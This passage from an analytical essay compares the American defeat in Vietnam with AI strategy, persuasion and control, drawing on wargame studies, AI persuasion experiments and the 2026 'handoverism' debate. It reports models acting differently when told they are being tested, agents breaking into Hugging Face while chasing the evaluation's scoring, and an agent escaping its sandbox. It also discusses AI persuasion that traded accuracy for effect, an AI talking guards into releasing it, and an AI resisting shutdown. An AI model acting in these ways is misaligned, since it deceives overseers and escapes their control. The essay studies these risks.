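The choice of score also affected which model looked competent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but in a real crisis the same restraint might have kept allies and voters on its side. Results without a deadline were also a poor guide to results with one. When there was a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six of its eight games, while Claude, which had won all six of its open-ended games against the other models, won only two of six.

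One of Claude's defeats resembles the intelligence failure before Tet. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, it held about four-fifths of the territorial lead it needed for outright victory. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In other games with deadlines, Payne found that models also noticed signs of danger and still predicted restraint. But Claude lost in the arena it was watching, so its defeat is evidence that a strong player can misread an opponent, and only indirect evidence that it would overlook a whole arena.

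*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) came closer to domestic politics. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that groups of students at American universities had used in four simulations. Three simulations were about international tensions over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. The models had to explain each choice, and another model labelled the reasons. One label, "domestic legitimacy", covered voters, public opinion, elections and political feasibility.

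The models' most common main reason was stability and avoiding escalation, which made up 34 to 38 percent of main reasons, depending on the model. Domestic legitimacy was seldom the main reason, but it made up roughly 13 to 21 percent of supporting reasons. Solopova and colleagues report no similar breakdown for the students, so the models may have given domestic politics as much weight as the students did.

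The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, and in 16 to 33 percent in the second. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single answer. The models therefore seem to have made their later choices without knowing how the earlier ones had turned out. This could explain much of the fall in agreement, so the fall may not show that the models' judgement drifts away from people's as a crisis develops.

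The most direct measurement comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five features of the war as either low or high, which gave 32 combinations, and each model rated every combination ten times. He then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The two rounds produced 12,800 judgments in total.

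The table shows how much the ratings changed when each feature went from low to high, measured in standard deviations of each model's ratings. Success and domestic support made the models more willing to fight, and the other three features made them less willing.

| Feature of the war | Ordinary prompt | With the sentence about a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
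| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Under the ordinary prompt, domestic support counted about half as much as the chance of success, but more than military deaths or economic cost. This is evidence that public support affects language models' answers when the models are given information about it.

Johnson's problem was different, because support for his war declined as it went on. Chupilkin's prompt presents support and success as separate forecasts, but during the Vietnam War, Americans' belief in victory probably affected their support. A model could give public support the right weight at the start of a war and still fail to predict that a long stalemate would erode it.

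All these results are also somewhat unstable. The sentence about a test lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. Older models could be more uniform. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models took countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions, and no model de-escalated over that period.

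A proper test of the fourth premise would hide from the model which contest is decisive. The instructions would cover territory and enemy losses, while public support fell in the background and ended the war once it dropped far enough. The clues would be in news reports and letters from legislators. The argument would be much weaker if capable models regularly checked public support and changed course in time, and much stronger if they won every battle until their own parliament stopped the war.

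### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and their early strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei. Feffer writes that Anthropic's model Claude helped the Pentagon identify and rank Iranian targets, and that Palantir's Maven platform coordinated the targeting. If so, the war would be an example of AI helping the stronger side win the part of a conflict that it could measure. But Feffer was writing an opinion column and gives no source for the claim about Claude. That is too little evidence to establish how much AI contributed to the strikes, so the war is more useful here as a comparison with Vietnam.

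Iran responded to a stronger air force by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which restricted the flow of oil and gas to the rest of the world and raised the price of petrol for American drivers. This is a better example than Tet of a weaker side shifting a conflict away from the battlefield, because Iran could expect the blockade to hurt its enemies economically without defeating them in battle.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports how several language models assessed the war as it unfolded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that if the strait stayed closed for more than three or four weeks, "economic pain will force European and Asian powers toward harder positions". The question was whether the war would spread, and the answer concerned foreign governments rather than American voters. Still, the answer took into account that economic pressure could change the politics of the war, which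 counts against the fourth premise.

American opinion was against the Iran war from the beginning. Approval had been below 40 percent since the first strikes, according to the Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*. By contrast, Americans generally supported the Vietnam War in its early years (McKenna, 2026, *Comparing the Iran and Vietnam wars*). By late July, two-thirds of Americans thought the Iran war had not been worthwhile, according to AP's *Americans turn against Iran war* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *54% See Iran War as ‘Wrong Decision’* found that 54 percent of voters called it the wrong decision. In a November poll, 71 percent wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war, including 51 percent of Republicans (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*).

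These polls asked different questions, so the difference between 54 and 71 percent does not mean that opposition grew by 17 points. Someone could approve of the original decision and still want the war to end, just as many Americans in 1968 gave answers about Vietnam that seemed inconsistent. The Iran war had never been popular, so there was also no sudden reversal like the one after Tet, when the share of hawks fell within weeks.

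The Democrats won control of Congress in November. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) calls the war one of the issues that lost the Republicans both chambers. Vespa's *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, cites polling in which the cost of living came first and the war was not a top issue. Both could be right, because the blockade made fuel more expensive, so some people who voted about prices were partly voting about the war. These polls don't show how many.

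Trump's government had already looked for a way out. In June, Asselin compared its memorandum with Iran to the Paris agreement of 1973, another attempt to negotiate an exit from an unpopular war. But five months later, Americans still wanted Congress to end the war. The war's unpopularity also doesn't mean that Iran won, since Iran lost its leader and suffered months of attacks.

Above all, Trump and his advisers, not an AI, decided to attack and defined success. If an AI did pick targets for them, it did the job they gave it. It did not lose the political contest, because nobody had asked it to win one. Even full proof of its role would mainly be evidence about leaders who relied on a powerful tool, much as American leaders did in Vietnam. We would still learn little about what an AI would overlook if it chose the strategy itself.

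### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents succeeded technically, but the break-in brought OpenAI political and legal trouble. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

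The federal response is harder to connect with the break-in. In September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. AI was politically contentious for many other reasons that autumn, so the government might have sought these commitments anyway.

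California's lawsuit fits part of the argument, because the state responded to a technical success by going to court, where skill at breaking into computers is no help. The agents' behavior also fits. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident in August, found that their main goal seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They focused on the contest being measured and paid little attention to how people outside it would react.

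But the agents did not misjudge a conflict as Westmoreland did, because they were not fighting California or trying to keep the public on their side. The state sued OpenAI, which has lawyers and executives to defend it and did not choose the attack as a strategy. The company also hasn't clearly lost anything that matters to it. The allegations in the lawsuit have not been proven, and if the court rejects them, the political damage from the break-in may be small.

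## The case that a capable AI would not make the American mistake

Developers train language models on so much published text that the training data of any model able to plan a military campaign almost certainly includes the history of Tet. By 1975 Kissinger and Mack had both explained in print how the Americans could win battles and lose the war. On this view, particular generals overlooked the political contest that decided the war, and a better-informed strategist would not repeat their mistake. A capable AI might also be good enough at politics to win that contest.

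### What a strategist can learn from reading

Much of the lesson was available to the Americans too, since the CIA had described the danger in 1966, though as a remote one. A strategist who knows that the will to fight can decide a war must still judge when it is about to, and no amount of reading can settle that. In Chupilkin's experiment, models gave weight to public support when the prompt told them how much there was, which is easier than judging when that support is about to decide a war.

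An AI might still have done better than MACV's staff with the same papers. Long before Arthur Goldberg compared enemy losses with enemy strength in March 1968, it could have made the same comparison every week. Getting the generals to accept the answer would have been harder, since CIA analysts had already told them their figures were wrong and had not persuaded them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that would give an AI a strategic advantage. This ability includes modelling people's psychology and persuading them. He thought an AI that had it could recruit human supporters or talk its guards into releasing it. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) applies Bostrom's ideas to war and quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains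 of interest".

A superintelligence is defined as outperforming people in a range of domains that surely includes politics, so by definition it could not be brilliant in battle and foolish about public opinion. But the Tet comparison concerns a system that is far better than people at some things and no better at others, and AI systems have so far been uneven in this way. Zweibelson also suggests that an advanced AI might develop theories of war that people could not follow, in which case people, not the AI, would fail to recognise the decisive contest.

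Some military writers reject the idea that a human commander would sense what a machine would miss. Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, want military research to assume that human intuition has "no inherent advantage over AI". They borrow three conditions for trustworthy expert judgment from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and prompt, clear feedback. Wars seldom provide any of these. Gerras and Hill also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat the predictions of clinical experts.

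Westmoreland fits their account well. He had only one Vietnam War to learn from, and much of his feedback came from body counts that some officers had invented. But an AI would face the same shortage of practice and feedback. Statistical formulas need many past cases with known results, and few wars resemble Vietnam. Gerras and Hill reply that newer systems can learn from very few examples, and that an AI survives its mistakes more easily than a soldier does. Surviving a mistake could help the AI in the next war, but it would not help the government that had just lost a war because of it. They offer the claim as an assumption for planning research, and accept that expert intuition may prove to be a human advantage. Their argument is a good reason not to expect a general to do better than an AI, but it does not show that the AI would do well.

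### How well AI persuades

Johnson saw that he was losing public support and could not stop it. An AI might have more success, because language models have become very good at changing people's minds in conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Four leading models of the time moved average agreement by between 8.6 and 11.8 points compared with a control group.

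When the researchers questioned participants again a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

The models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and found that training or prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to make so many claims runs out of true ones.

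In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well AI models could change people's views of political candidates, with about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

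These experiments did not show whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The middle column of the table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat.

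| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. Their disadvantage seems to have been speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

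The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

### From a changed answer to a nation's will

The donations and the number of people who changed sides suggest that participants did more than move a slider. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group.

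But sustaining a nation's will is different from persuading study participants, who had agreed to a conversation in which nobody argued the other side. In a war, both sides could use persuasive AI, and if their systems were equally good, the effects might largely cancel out. Such AI need not be expensive. In the 2025 study, extra training raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

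Events also affect public opinion. Johnson's 1967 publicity campaign improved the polls a little, but then the attacks on the cities contradicted it. An AI could have talked to every voter again each week, which no human campaign could have done, but these experiments do not show whether persuasion survives months of bad news. Better arguments also would not have produced an acceptable way to end the war.

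Breaking an enemy's will may be easier than sustaining support at home, because the persuader can use bad news instead of explaining it away. An AI working for Hanoi in March 1968 could have made its case to Americans largely with true statements about casualties and General Wheeler's request for more troops. A government defending a failing war would have fewer helpful facts and be more tempted to let its AI invent some. If voters found out, the government would have the same credibility problem as Johnson.

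Persuasive skill is therefore good evidence against the idea that AI is weak in politics, but weaker evidence that an AI could hold a country together through a long and costly war.

### Which kinds of AI are in Washington's position

Tet worked against a government that could withdraw from the war, answered to voters and allowed free reporting. These conditions apply very differently to an AI acting on its own, an AI that still needs people, and people who use AI.

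| Who is fighting | Could it give up and survive? | Does it need the consent of voters? | Can the people it depends on learn of its failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States in 1968 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that needs nobody | Perhaps not, if people would shut it down | No | It depends on no one |
| An AI that needs people for electricity, chips and permission | Only if they let it keep running | Indirectly | Yes, unless it can hide them |
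| A democratic government using AI | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A dictatorship using AI | It depends on the war | No | Only in part |
| A company using AI | Usually, by withdrawing a product | Indirectly, through laws and courts | Yes, where the press is free |

An AI that ran its own power stations and chip factories would be in a different position from Washington's in 1968. It would have no voters, and if people meant to destroy it, it would have as much at stake as Hanoi did. A shock like Tet works by persuading one side that the war is no longer worth fighting, but such an AI might have nothing to gain by stopping.

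A capable AI could still make Hanoi's mistake. Like such an AI, Le Duan did not answer to voters or a free press, yet he misjudged how people in the southern cities would behave. An AI that planned on human cooperation and did not get it would be in a similar position, although the error would harm it less than it harmed him if the AI really needed nobody.

The comparison fits better while an AI depends on people. Portugal's dictatorship had no voters to fear, but it lost its African wars when its own officers overthrew it. Depending on people who can refuse to cooperate may therefore matter more than facing elections. For an AI, those people would include the companies that train it, the utilities that supply its electricity and the officials who issue permits.

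There are signs that people can refuse to let an AI continue. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The agent's technical success led its makers to pause their work. But a company made that decision, not the public, and nothing suggests that the agent was fighting for permission to continue.

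The public has some power over the data centres that AI runs on. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and only 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby. Since 77 percent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices, much of the opposition may be about bills rather than AI. Developers can also build elsewhere. Local opposition could raise the cost of AI without giving anyone control over what it does.

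A democratic government that uses AI in a distant war matches the original case most closely, because its voters still decide whether the war goes on. But if machines replaced soldiers, fewer of the country's own people would die, and Mueller's research suggests that support for the war would fall more slowly. Higher prices could still turn voters against the war, as the blockade of Hormuz shows. A company has a simpler choice than a government at war, since it can usually abandon a product and keep its other business.

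### People winning the tests and losing the argument

People could also be the side that makes the American mistake. Suppose engineers keep every AI inside its sandbox, catch every attempt at sabotage and build systems that do what people ask. People would have won each technical contest but could still lose control by deciding to give it up.

The American army's victories did little to win the political contest in 1968. Technical success in making AI safe could make the political contest over AI harder, because a record of safe and excellent decisions is the best argument for letting AI make more of them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes the reasoning that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take control comes to seem irrational or even unethical.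 Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer.

Critics call this view "handoverism". Few people defend it in full, but the writer Scott Alexander has come close. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as writing that if people built a godlike AI and were convinced it shared their values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction", and humanity's too. Teslo asks how most of humanity would have consented to this, and doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent.

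The argument became a public quarrel between companies on 25 November 2026. Citing anonymous sources, Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The article also quoted Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

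Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing governance to AI and says society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He wrote that giving AI more autonomy in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, would often save lives, but that society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs and to limit how far AI builds its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

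Amodei's rivals also defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with him on this. Elon Musk was more pessimistic and repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology to enhance the human brain. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

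OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

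By then every executive in the dispute except Musk had publicly favoured people staying in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but argues that no laboratory has a workable alternative to handover. The only less bad option he knows of is to avoid building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders support the original charge. He also says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

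If Williams is right about the public, people are unlikely to lose this argument in an open vote, but they might lose it by coming to believe that the outcome is already fixed. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing for himself and not for the company, argues against what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. He had told an audience at Harvard in October that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI laboratory similarly told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other.

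This is close to Clausewitz's account of how a side that could fight on decides to stop because it has come to see success as improbable. But the Americans could leave Vietnam and remain a great power, while people who gave control to a superintelligence might never be able to take it back. Surrendering early would therefore harm them far more than leaving Vietnam harmed the United States, unless the AI turned out to be as benevolent as its supporters hope.

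Control could also pass to AI systems without anyone deciding to give it up. Amodei's line between governing and completing tasks is clear when the task is driving one car, but less clear when AI systems do most of the work in finance, medicine and public administration and the officials nominally in charge can no longer follow it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will not understand what is happening. Voters could then keep all their formal powers but be unable to use them.
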